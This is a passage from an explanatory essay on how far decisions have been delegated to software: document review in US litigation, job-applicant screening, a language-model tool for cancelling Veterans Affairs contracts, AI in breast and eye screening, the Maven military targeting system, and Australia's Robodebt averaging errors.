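Most of the trouble came from people's choice of words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" along with some names. People who were critical of what had happened tended to write "accident", but those who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everybody knew why they were there. The search was therefore weakest at finding letters from some of the people a lawyer would most want to read.

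Searchers missed more relevant documents whenever they shortened a long list of results by adding another word to the search. Suppose a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a useful word, and 70% of the relevant documents contain it. The chance of finding a given relevant document with that word is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the figures for a second word are 50% and 60%, its chance is 0.30. A search that requires both words has only a 0.42 × 0.30 = 0.126 chance of finding the document, if the words occur independently.

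Salton (1986), a pioneer of text retrieval, replied that a better method of weighting the search terms might have improved the results. That is a fair objection, and the 20% figure comes from one system and one case. The software is harder to blame for the lawyers' overconfidence. They overestimated recall by a factor of almost four, even though they knew the case better than anyone.

### Learning from lawyers' labels

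In a keyword search, people write the rule and the computer applies it. Technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, replaces the written rule with a model. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the model learns which features go with each label and scores the rest. Lawyers then read the highest-ranked documents and check a sample of those they plan to discard.

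Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, appears to have been the first US judge to approve the method in a published opinion. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination in pay and promotion, and MSL had about three million emails to search. *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012) describes the procedure in detail.

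MSL began with a random sample of 2,399 emails, which senior lawyers labelled. Under the standard formula, estimating a percentage to within two points with 95% confidence requires at most 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 2,401 items, and a small correction for a collection of three million reduces this to 2,399. The lawyers added documents they had picked by hand and the top fifty results of various keyword searches, and they labelled another 4,000 documents found with keywords the plaintiffs had suggested.

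The software then gave every email a score from 100 to 0. In each of seven rounds, the lawyers were to read at least 500 more documents to see whether the software was still finding new relevant ones. After the last round, they would read a random sample of 2,399 discarded emails. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every document it examined, including those it had labelled irrelevant, except for confidential communications with lawyers. The plaintiffs could then challenge a bad label before the model learned from it.

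The sides also fought over the cutoff. MSL wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-scoring emails, which would cost $200,000 at about $5 per document. Peck called this "a pig in a poke". He wanted to see how many important documents fell below a cutoff before he approved it. The plaintiffs complained that nobody had said how many relevant documents among the discards would be too many. Peck thought it too early to say, because one highly important email might mean retraining the software, while several that repeated known facts might not matter.

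Peck's approval was narrower than its reputation suggests. Both sides had already accepted predictive coding in principle, and he wrote that his opinion did not make it compulsory or endorse any product. Even so, by 2015 a court in the same district was describing a producing party's right to use the method as "black letter law", in a ruling quoted in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026).

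Lawyers usually still read the documents they hand over. But nobody reads most of the documents that score below the threshold, so for those the model's score is already the final decision.

### Checking the discards

The safeguard is to sample the discards. Suppose a review finds 36,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000. Lawyers read a random 1,500 of the discards and find 15 relevant. That share, 1%, is called the elusion rate.

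Missed documents ≈ 0.01 × 900,000 = 9,000

Recall ≈ 36,000 / (36,000 + 9,000) = 80%

Fifteen is a small number to base this estimate on. A 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from roughly 0.6% to 1.6%, so the review missed between about 5,000 and 15,000 documents, and recall lies between about 71% and 88%. Halving that range would take a sample about four times as large, or 6,000 documents.

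An elusion rate means little without the number of relevant documents found. If the review had found 3,600 relevant documents instead of 36,000, the same 1% elusion rate would imply a recall of 3,600 / 12,600, or 29%, and a lawyer could still accurately report that "99% of the discards were irrelevant."

The check also depends on the person who reads the sample, because missing relevant documents makes the software look better. If she overlooks a third of them, she finds 10 instead of 15, and the estimate of recall rises from 80% to 86%.

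A sample is also unlikely to include a single decisive document. If one email among the 900,000 discards would win the case, a sample of 1,500 has a 1 in 600 chance of including it. Peck's concern about highly important documents was reasonable, but sampling can address it only when the discards contain many of them.

### How reliable are human reviewers?

The case for letting software review documents is that people are not very good at it. Peck relied on two studies when he called the idea that manual review is the gold standard "a myth".

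Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) had people and computer systems repeat a review that lawyers had already done. Human reviewers agreed with each other on about 70–75% of documents, and the two computer systems matched the original review at least as well as the new human teams did. A slide deck from the College of Law Practice Management (2011) gives a much lower figure from the same study, an overlap of only 16% to 28% between any two sets of reviewers.

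Both figures can be right because they measure different things. For example, if two reviewers each mark 200 of 1,000 documents as relevant, and 75 of those are the same, they agree on those 75 and on the 675 that neither marked, so their agreement is 75%. But they share only 75 of the 325 documents that at least one of them marked, so their overlap is 23%. Because most documents in a lawsuit are irrelevant, agreement makes reviewers look more consistent than they are about the relevant ones. Overlap is more useful for judging whether a second team would have produced the same documents.

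The other study, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), used data from a 2009 public competition in legal search. Two competing teams that used software did better than the official human assessors would have done by reading every document. On average, people had to read only 1.9% of the documents, according to the passage that Peck quotes. The gain was mostly in precision. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, recall was similar for the two methods, and manual reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents.

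These results are good evidence against reading every document by hand, but weaker evidence for any particular product. Grossman and Cormack warned that technology-assisted reviews differ in quality, and their results came from two successful teams in a competition, not from a typical law office. The Roitblat study used another human review as the standard for comparison, and that review had errors of its own. Neither study tested a language model.

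Human inconsistency also depends a lot on who is reading. Blair and Maron gave their two lawyers the same documents more than once, without telling them, and the lawyers' judgements were almost perfectly consistent. But these were the lead lawyers, judging requests they had written themselves. Large reviews usually go to junior staff, who apply somebody else's idea of relevance for weeks. Predictive coding has an advantage here because it can apply the judgement of a few senior lawyers to millions of documents, but it repeats their mistakes just as consistently. A tired reader misses a document here and there, whereas a model that has never learned what "unfortunate situation" refers to may miss every letter that uses the phrase.

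### A language model makes the final call

*Schulte v. LinkedIn* is an antitrust case brought by people who paid for LinkedIn's Premium service and say they were overcharged. On 15 May 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs a list of 25 keyword searches that it would run on the files of 19 employees. It would then filter the results with Relativity aiR, a review tool built on a language model. The searches left 204,444 documents for the tool to review. When the plaintiffs asked for details, LinkedIn disclosed that it had used no training set, that the tool was making the final decisions on relevance, and that people were checking samples from each category of result.

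The tool works differently from MSL's software. As ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* explains, lawyers describe in ordinary language what counts as relevant, and the model compares each document's text with that description. It returns a recommendation, the passages it relied on and a rationale. According to Berman and colleagues, it also produces a score and a short argument against its own conclusion. Lawyers can test their description on documents that people have already reviewed and then reword it.

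The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the keyword searches, to make LinkedIn run the tool over all the files, and to order LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order she signed on 30 June 2026.

She found that the plaintiffs had not shown anything wrong with LinkedIn's 25 searches. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and putting everything through the tool would have been a substantial burden. She did tell the two sides to discuss the wording of the searches within 21 days. On the error figures, LinkedIn had already met the parties' discovery agreement by disclosing that it would use technology-assisted review. To get more, the plaintiffs had to point to a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced, and the number of documents was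 not enough, according to the passages of the order that eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reproduces.

The best evidence of a deficiency would be the elusion rate, which only LinkedIn can measure. But the plaintiffs must show a deficiency before they can get that rate. They can compare LinkedIn's documents with documents they obtained elsewhere, or look for email threads with missing replies, but these methods only work if they already hold part of what is missing.

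An elusion rate would not have settled the matter anyway, because it covers only the documents that reached the tool. Suppose the keyword searches let through 60% of the relevant documents and the tool found 90% of those. Overall recall would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, and a sample of the tool's discards would include none of the 40% lost at the start. These figures are invented, and nobody outside LinkedIn knows the real ones. After Blair and Maron, it is a little surprising that the argument focused so much more on the language model than on the 25 searches.

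In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), now a lawyer in private practice, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. "Accept" is too strong, because the plaintiffs never contested that use of the tool and Beeler therefore had no reason to rule on it. They had at first called the whole process "inappropriate", according to Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, but they asked the court for something narrower. Toal and colleagues also note that Beeler did not declare that she was approving the use of AI.

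Her order therefore leaves open whether a model may make the final decisions when the other side objects, and how accurate it has to be. It also leaves open whether the lawyers' instructions to the model, or the reasons it generates, can stay confidential. The order binds no other court. Two days later, in a case between the Federal Trade Commission and Uber, a court in the same district ruled the other way on disclosure, ordering Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant. Berman and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the discovery agreement in *Schulte*.

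Lawyers disagree about whether the language model changes anything important. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) treats it as another predictive engine in a process that courts have known for years. *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate*, from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, says it is not traditional technology-assisted review. Arnold & Porter have a point about rejected documents, since earlier software also rejected some that nobody had read. But the handling of selected documents has changed. In the older process, a lawyer usually read them and could overrule the score. At LinkedIn, people checked relevance only in samples, which puts the relevance decision at step 5. Lawyers may still have read the selected documents for other reasons, such as removing confidential legal advice.

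LinkedIn's lawyers may nevertheless have had better control over the criterion than MSL's did, because a page of instructions is easier to read and correct than a set of weights learned from thousands of labels. The opposing side had less control than in the MSL case. In 2012 the MSL plaintiffs were to see the training documents, the labels and the sample of discarded documents. In 2026 the LinkedIn plaintiffs got the search terms and a short description of the process.

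### Screening job applicants

Besides scoring applications, hiring software can reject anyone whose answers on the application form don't meet the employer's requirements. A score can matter even when a person reads the application afterwards, since experiments suggest that recruiters tend to follow such advice. A language model used for screening may also favour CVs that a language model wrote.

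Many large employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in northern California, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

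Workday argued that it supplies software and that its customers do the hiring. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose and the theory that it is an employment agency. She let Mobley go ahead with the claim that the tools have a discriminatory effect and that Workday is liable as the employers' agent. Assuming the facts in the complaint were true, as a judge must at that stage, she reasoned that the software takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than only applying the employers' criteria mechanically.

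In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally on behalf of other people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period. That number includes rejections by people who only used Workday to record them, although it gets quoted as though an AI system had made all those decisions. In July 2025, Lin extended the group to applicants scored or ranked by HiredScore, a screening product that Workday had bought.

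None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. To find out, the plaintiffs need records of how it scored people, which has led to discovery disputes. These go to the same magistrate judge as LinkedIn's. In May 2025, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Beeler, 2025) set a timetable for both sides to file their arguments on one of them.

### Flagging contracts at Veterans Affairs

In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, placed software engineer Sahil Lavingia at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans. His job included finding contracts to cancel. ProPublica obtained the code he wrote to do this (Roberts, Coleman and Umansky, 2025, *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*).

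The program sent a language model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, though many contracts are far longer. The model had to classify each contract as "munchable" or not, meaning whether the department could do without it. Its instructions were to spare direct patient care and to flag work that was several layers removed from it or that the department's own staff could do. The model had no information about what the staff could do, so its judgments on that point were guesses.

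It also got basic facts wrong, valuing more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth about $35,000. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts in all. Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and simply acting on its output, and both he and the department said that staff reviewed the flagged contracts before anyone cancelled them.

ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. It could not establish the total number of cancellations, or whether the department would have cancelled those contracts without the flag. If staff did review the list, this was step 3, a recommendation. How much they decided themselves depends on how long they had for each contract and whether they read past the first 2,500 words.

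### Criteria, rejects and appeals

| | Documents at LinkedIn | Job applications through Workday | Veterans Affairs contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion | LinkedIn's lawyers, in search terms and instructions | The employer sets the requirements, and Workday designs the scoring tools | A DOGE engineer, in his instructions to the model |
| Who sees the rejects | LinkedIn's reviewers, in samples | The employer, if it looks | Department staff, who get the list of flagged contracts |
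| Who can appeal | The plaintiffs, to a judge, if they can show a specific deficiency | The applicant, by suing | The contractor, mostly for money; patients have no direct route |

The contract tool used the crudest method of the three, but its mistakes were the easiest to catch because it listed the contracts it rejected. Anyone who knew the hospital could have pointed out that the device was in use. When screening software rejects a document or an applicant, no one sees the rejected item unless they go looking for it.

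Opportunities to appeal follow almost the opposite pattern. LinkedIn's opponents have lawyers, a list of the search terms and a judge who already knows the case. A contractor at least learns that its contract has ended. But US agencies can generally cancel a contract for their own convenience, and the contractor then recovers its costs but seldom gets the work back. A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. Mobley had to infer it from the time on an email, and two years after he sued, he and Workday were still arguing over evidence.

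## How far has image scanning moved from marking pictures to making decisions?

Researchers can count the breast cancers that screening missed, with and without AI, because a woman whose cancer was missed usually develops symptoms and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. Mistakes in document review are harder to count, since a relevant file that the software misses may never be found. Military analysts use similar image-scanning software to look for targets in drone and satellite images, but there is very little public information about its mistakes.

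### Two radiologists for every image

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, or both see something suspicious, a meeting or a third reader usually decides whether to call the woman back for more tests, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. The second reader catches cancers that the first one misses, but most of the work is looking at healthy breasts, because screening finds cancer in only five or six of every 1,000 women. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

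The most modest use of software is to mark suspicious areas for the radiologists to consider. It can also act as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which any image above a set score went to the meeting even if both radiologists had passed it. The study also tested software in place of one of the two radiologists. One radiologist with the software found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women.

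Other designs use the software's risk score to decide how many people look at an image, or whether anyone does.

| Design | Who reads a low-scoring image | Who reads a high-scoring image | Step of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking suspicious areas | Two radiologists | Two radiologists, with marks | 3 |
| Replacing one reader | One radiologist and the software | The same, then a meeting | 3 |
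| Triage | One radiologist | Two radiologists, with marks | 3 for the finding, 5 for the number of readers |
| Clearing normal images | Nobody | Two radiologists, with AI support | 5 for cleared images, 3 for the rest |

### What MASAI found

The Swedish MASAI trial tested triage. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system that scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were told to turn on the marks around suspicious areas only after reading the image themselves.

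*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. The final publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026), added interval cancers, which are cancers doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
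|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI system removed the second reader from nine in ten examinations. Radiologists using it did 44.2% fewer readings but found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

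The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The trial was designed to show that their rate was no more than 20% higher with AI. It met that target, as the rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. But the reduction could easily be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless states that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following".

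Sensitivity is the medical name for recall. Here it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates above correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without:

With AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. The next screening round would probably have found many of the rest, and finding them earlier could well help. Some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not rise. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from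 breast cancer, but the trial did not measure deaths.

Radiologists also rejected much of what the software flagged. They were told to call back women with risk scores in about the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues conclude that leaving this decision to radiologists kept false alarms low. They showed radiologists the scores to make them slower to call back low-risk women and less likely to overlook something in high-risk ones. Showing scores can also do harm when a score is wrong, because radiologists sometimes follow bad advice.

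MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, on Norwegian images, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version, but did no better on interval cancers. A programme that buys the new version is probably getting a somewhat better product, but not the same one that MASAI tested.

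### What PRAIM adds

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites and was more than four times as large as MASAI. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company whose staff co-wrote the paper. It tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert highlighted the area and prompted her to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

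After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women when AI was used and 5.7 when it wasn't, an increase of 17.6%. The call-back rate was about the same. But the unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported benefit depends on the adjustment.

Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust their results because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read all the tagged examinations with the software and then switched back to their usual program, which had a better zoom and made meetings with colleagues easier. This put easy cases in the AI group and left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Without an adjustment, software that had no effect would have appeared to reduce cancer detection.

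The adjustment gave most weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, given who was reading and whether the software had tagged the images as normal. It cannot remove differences that neither factor captures, such as a radiologist switching programs because something in an image bothered her, even though the software had tagged it as normal. As a check, the researchers looked for an effect where there should have been none and found a difference of only 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the confidence interval was wide, from −9.9% to +11.6%.

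In MASAI, a computer randomly assigned each woman to a group before any radiologist had seen her images. With more than 50,000 women in each group, the groups should be alike even in ways nobody measured, so MASAI is better evidence than PRAIM that AI caused the improvement. PRAIM shows how the technology works under more varied conditions, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, compared with 16 radiologists and one type of machine in MASAI.

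### Images that nobody reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, radiologists would have had 56.7% less reading to do, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading. Screening would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, or about one per 7,700 examinations. That figure excludes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because those only appear during follow-up.

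In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, researchers led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, Spain, tested an AI screening strategy on 31,301 women. Software classified low-risk examinations as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The same women's examinations also had ordinary double reading for comparison. The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but the share of women called back rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That rise was too large to meet the trial's own standard for being no worse than double reading, although Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reported that the strategy had met it.

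For every 1,000 women, the strategy found one more cancer and called back seven more women. Ordinary double reading called back about 7.6 women for each cancer found, so the extra call-backs found cancer at roughly the same rate as the usual ones.

Another approach leaves the uncertain cases to people. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a test on past examinations in which the software decided alone when its estimate was certain enough, and radiologists read the remaining 61.9%. Cancer detection was the same as when two radiologists read every examination. The approach depends on the software making most of its errors when its estimates are uncertain, and a clinic would have to check this on its own patients.

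Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they lack staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Letting AI clear images without a human reader faces legal as well as medical obstacles. German screening requires two independent readers, and US federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram.

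### Diagnosis without a specialist

Regulators accepted autonomous diagnosis earlier in eye screening. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of the harm. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for this damage. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist or come back in a year. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. The FDA later authorised two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

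Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues published the main evidence for IDx-DR in 2018, from a trial with 900 participants at ten US primary care sites. Measured against expert grading of more detailed images, the system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The trial did not follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight.

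Missing one patient in eight is a lot if the alternative is a specialist, but many people with diabetes never see one. In a 2024 randomised trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues with 164 young patients, everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. For the rest of those referred, the practical alternative to the machine was no examination. However, a specialist might also notice glaucoma or a tumour, which IDx-DR does not look for.

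The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which writes reports on chest X-rays where it finds nothing abnormal. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3%. But it cleared only 120 images, 7.8% of the total, partly because about 72% of these patients had an abnormal X-ray, whereas nearly all women in breast screening are healthy. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised trial of software with a smaller role, which changes the order in which staff deal with X-rays.

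European certification allows a company to sell its product, but it does not determine who is responsible for a report. EU radiation law makes a practitioner clinically responsible for every medical X-ray, including evaluating the result. Photographing the retina involves no such radiation, so the rule does not apply to eye screening.

When software only advises, a patient with a missed diagnosis would normally sue the doctor or hospital. That makes less sense if no doctor looked at the image. The American Medical Association says developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis, and the company behind IDx-DR took out malpractice insurance. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect in complicated products. Courts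 have largely yet to decide how to divide the blame between a manufacturer and a clinic that took blurred photographs.

### From labelling drone video to Maven Smart System

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In the founding memo, the department asked for software to augment or automate part of that analysis, initially in the campaign against Islamic State. Google was the first major technology partner. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts that Google declined to renew its contract in 2018, after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir, a data analysis company, later became the main contractor.

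The Maven Smart System now covers much more than video. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, it combines data from over 150 sources, including satellites, radar and intercepted signals. Its role is easiest to understand if we separate detection, nomination and approval.

In detection, the software finds an object in an image and classifies it, for example as a vehicle, which is close to marking a mammogram. Maven draws yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike areas.

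Nominating an object means proposing it as a target to attack. This requires judging what the object is doing and who is in it, which its shape alone does not show. Maven can turn a detection into a targeting file and recommend an aircraft and weapon for the strike, which puts it at step 3. A commander then receives the options.

The public record describes the decision to approve a strike as a human one. The 2026 defence authorisation act calls targeting and launch authorisation "inherently governmental" functions, according to a copy of a Tom's Hardware article on SoylentNews. US law uses that phrase mainly to keep work from being given to private contractors. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every strike. The directive was also written for weapons, while Maven is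 software that advises the people who use them.

Automation has gone further in the reports that commanders read. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the agency that analyses satellite images for the US government, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no person involved in distributing it. Commanders still decide how to act on such a report, but no analyst checks it first.

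### The Pentagon's account and its critics

Pentagon officials describe Maven mainly by its speed and scale. In Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, James Mazol, a senior research official, says the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran began. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, says AI helps leaders make better decisions faster and that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. His figure works out to an average of 342 targets a day, within the 300 to 500 that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated three weeks into the campaign.

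These numbers measure output, not how many of the 13,000 were the right targets or how many strikes would have happened without Maven. In April, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the system was performing in the war, Newsmax reported.

The critics' most detailed case comes from the 2019 raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Shabibi (2026) describes it in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by the casualty-monitoring group Airwars and *The Intercept* that draws on journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

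If Barakat's account is true, the software was right about the vehicle, and the commander made the fatal mistake of treating the people inside as enemies. But without the detection there might have been no strike, so leaving the final decision to a human does not make the detection harmless.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that same year, so comparing harm before and after Maven's arrival can't isolate the software's effect. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified. His more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is easier to defend.

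### Why the same step has different consequences

In MASAI, 772 of the 1,110 women called back with the help of AI did not have cancer. Doctors still consider this a good screening programme, even though about seven in ten positive decisions were wrong. Women who are called back have more images taken and perhaps a biopsy, which show that most of them are healthy before anyone treats them for cancer. The wait is frightening and a biopsy is unpleasant, but these tests can correct the mistake. No later test could help the people wrongly hit by military strikes with the same error rate.

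The important difference between mammogram screening and military targeting is that a doctor's decision to call a woman back starts days or weeks of checking, while a decision to strike may end the checking within minutes. The time spent on each case is a poor guide to this difference. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for an examination tagged as normal and 99 seconds for one that triggered an alert. Whitworth has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and Tom's Hardware reports that one army corps used about 20 people for targeting work that took around 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation, which is longer than most mammogram readings take. The staffing and output figures come from different settings, so this is only an illustration.

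Medicine also has far better data on outcomes. Swedish researchers could link each scan to a cancer registry and, two years later, count the cancers that screening had missed. After an air strike, investigators may be unable to reach the site and cannot question the people who were killed, and the force that carried out the attack usually decides whether to accept a claim about the strike. Engineers can train medical software on biopsy results, but they have no comparable source of confirmed answers for many military targets.

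Independent testing is limited too. Testers outside the program can measure how often software mislabels objects and whether operators notice, although nobody could randomly assign villages to targeting with and without AI. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office and closed its center for protecting civilians. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that inspectors under a Cold War treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but no comparable test exists for AI systems.

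A hospital that stops trusting its software can return to double reading if it still employs enough radiologists. The Pentagon may find it harder to go back to its older tools, because Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" data analysis systems, according to its AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

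## When automated decisions go wrong, can people take them back?

Public agencies have had to withdraw thousands of automated decisions. Australia cancelled debts it had claimed from about 433,000 people. Michigan reversed tens of thousands of findings of unemployment fraud, and the Netherlands is still compensating parents whom its tax office wrongly pursued over childcare benefits. Officials in all three places had the technical means to stop the system at any time, but they took from nearly two to about seven years to do so.

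### How averaging produced false debts

People who receive Australian unemployment or student benefits report their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency, which pays them less for fortnights in which they earned more. The tax office records the total that each employer paid a person over a year or a period of employment. In July 2015, after a pilot, the Department of Human Services began using software to compare the two records and claim money back from recipients. Successive versions of the scheme had several official names, but Australians call all of them Robodebt.

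In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved a first settlement with the victims, Murphy (2021) described the procedure. The software divided the tax office's income total evenly among the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported. If this pointed to an overpayment, the system sent a letter asking her to confirm or correct the tax office's information. If she did not reply in time, or her reply did not explain the difference, the software assumed she had earned the same amount every fortnight. A second letter stated how much she owed.

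Take a casual worker who earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year (13 fortnights) and claims no benefits during that time. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, truthfully reports that she earned nothing, and receives a full benefit of A$550. Her employer's record shows A$15,600 for the whole year. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. (The figures are invented and the real income test was more complicated.)

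Averaged income = 15,600 / 26 = A$600 a fortnight

Benefit at that income = 550 − 0.5 × (600 − 100) = A$300

Apparent overpayment = 13 × (550 − 300) = A$3,250

She owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of A$3,250, or A$3,575 with the 10% penalty that the department often added. Averaging would produce the same figures for someone who did earn A$600 every fortnight, hid it for the 13 fortnights in which she claimed benefits, and really owed the money.

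ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes social policy professor Peter Whiteford's analysis of government data, which found that almost no recipients with earnings had a completely stable income. The legal objection, as a lawyer told LSJ, an Australian law journal, was that an annual figure cannot establish what someone earned in a particular past fortnight, which is what the department needed to know.

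### Who had to prove what

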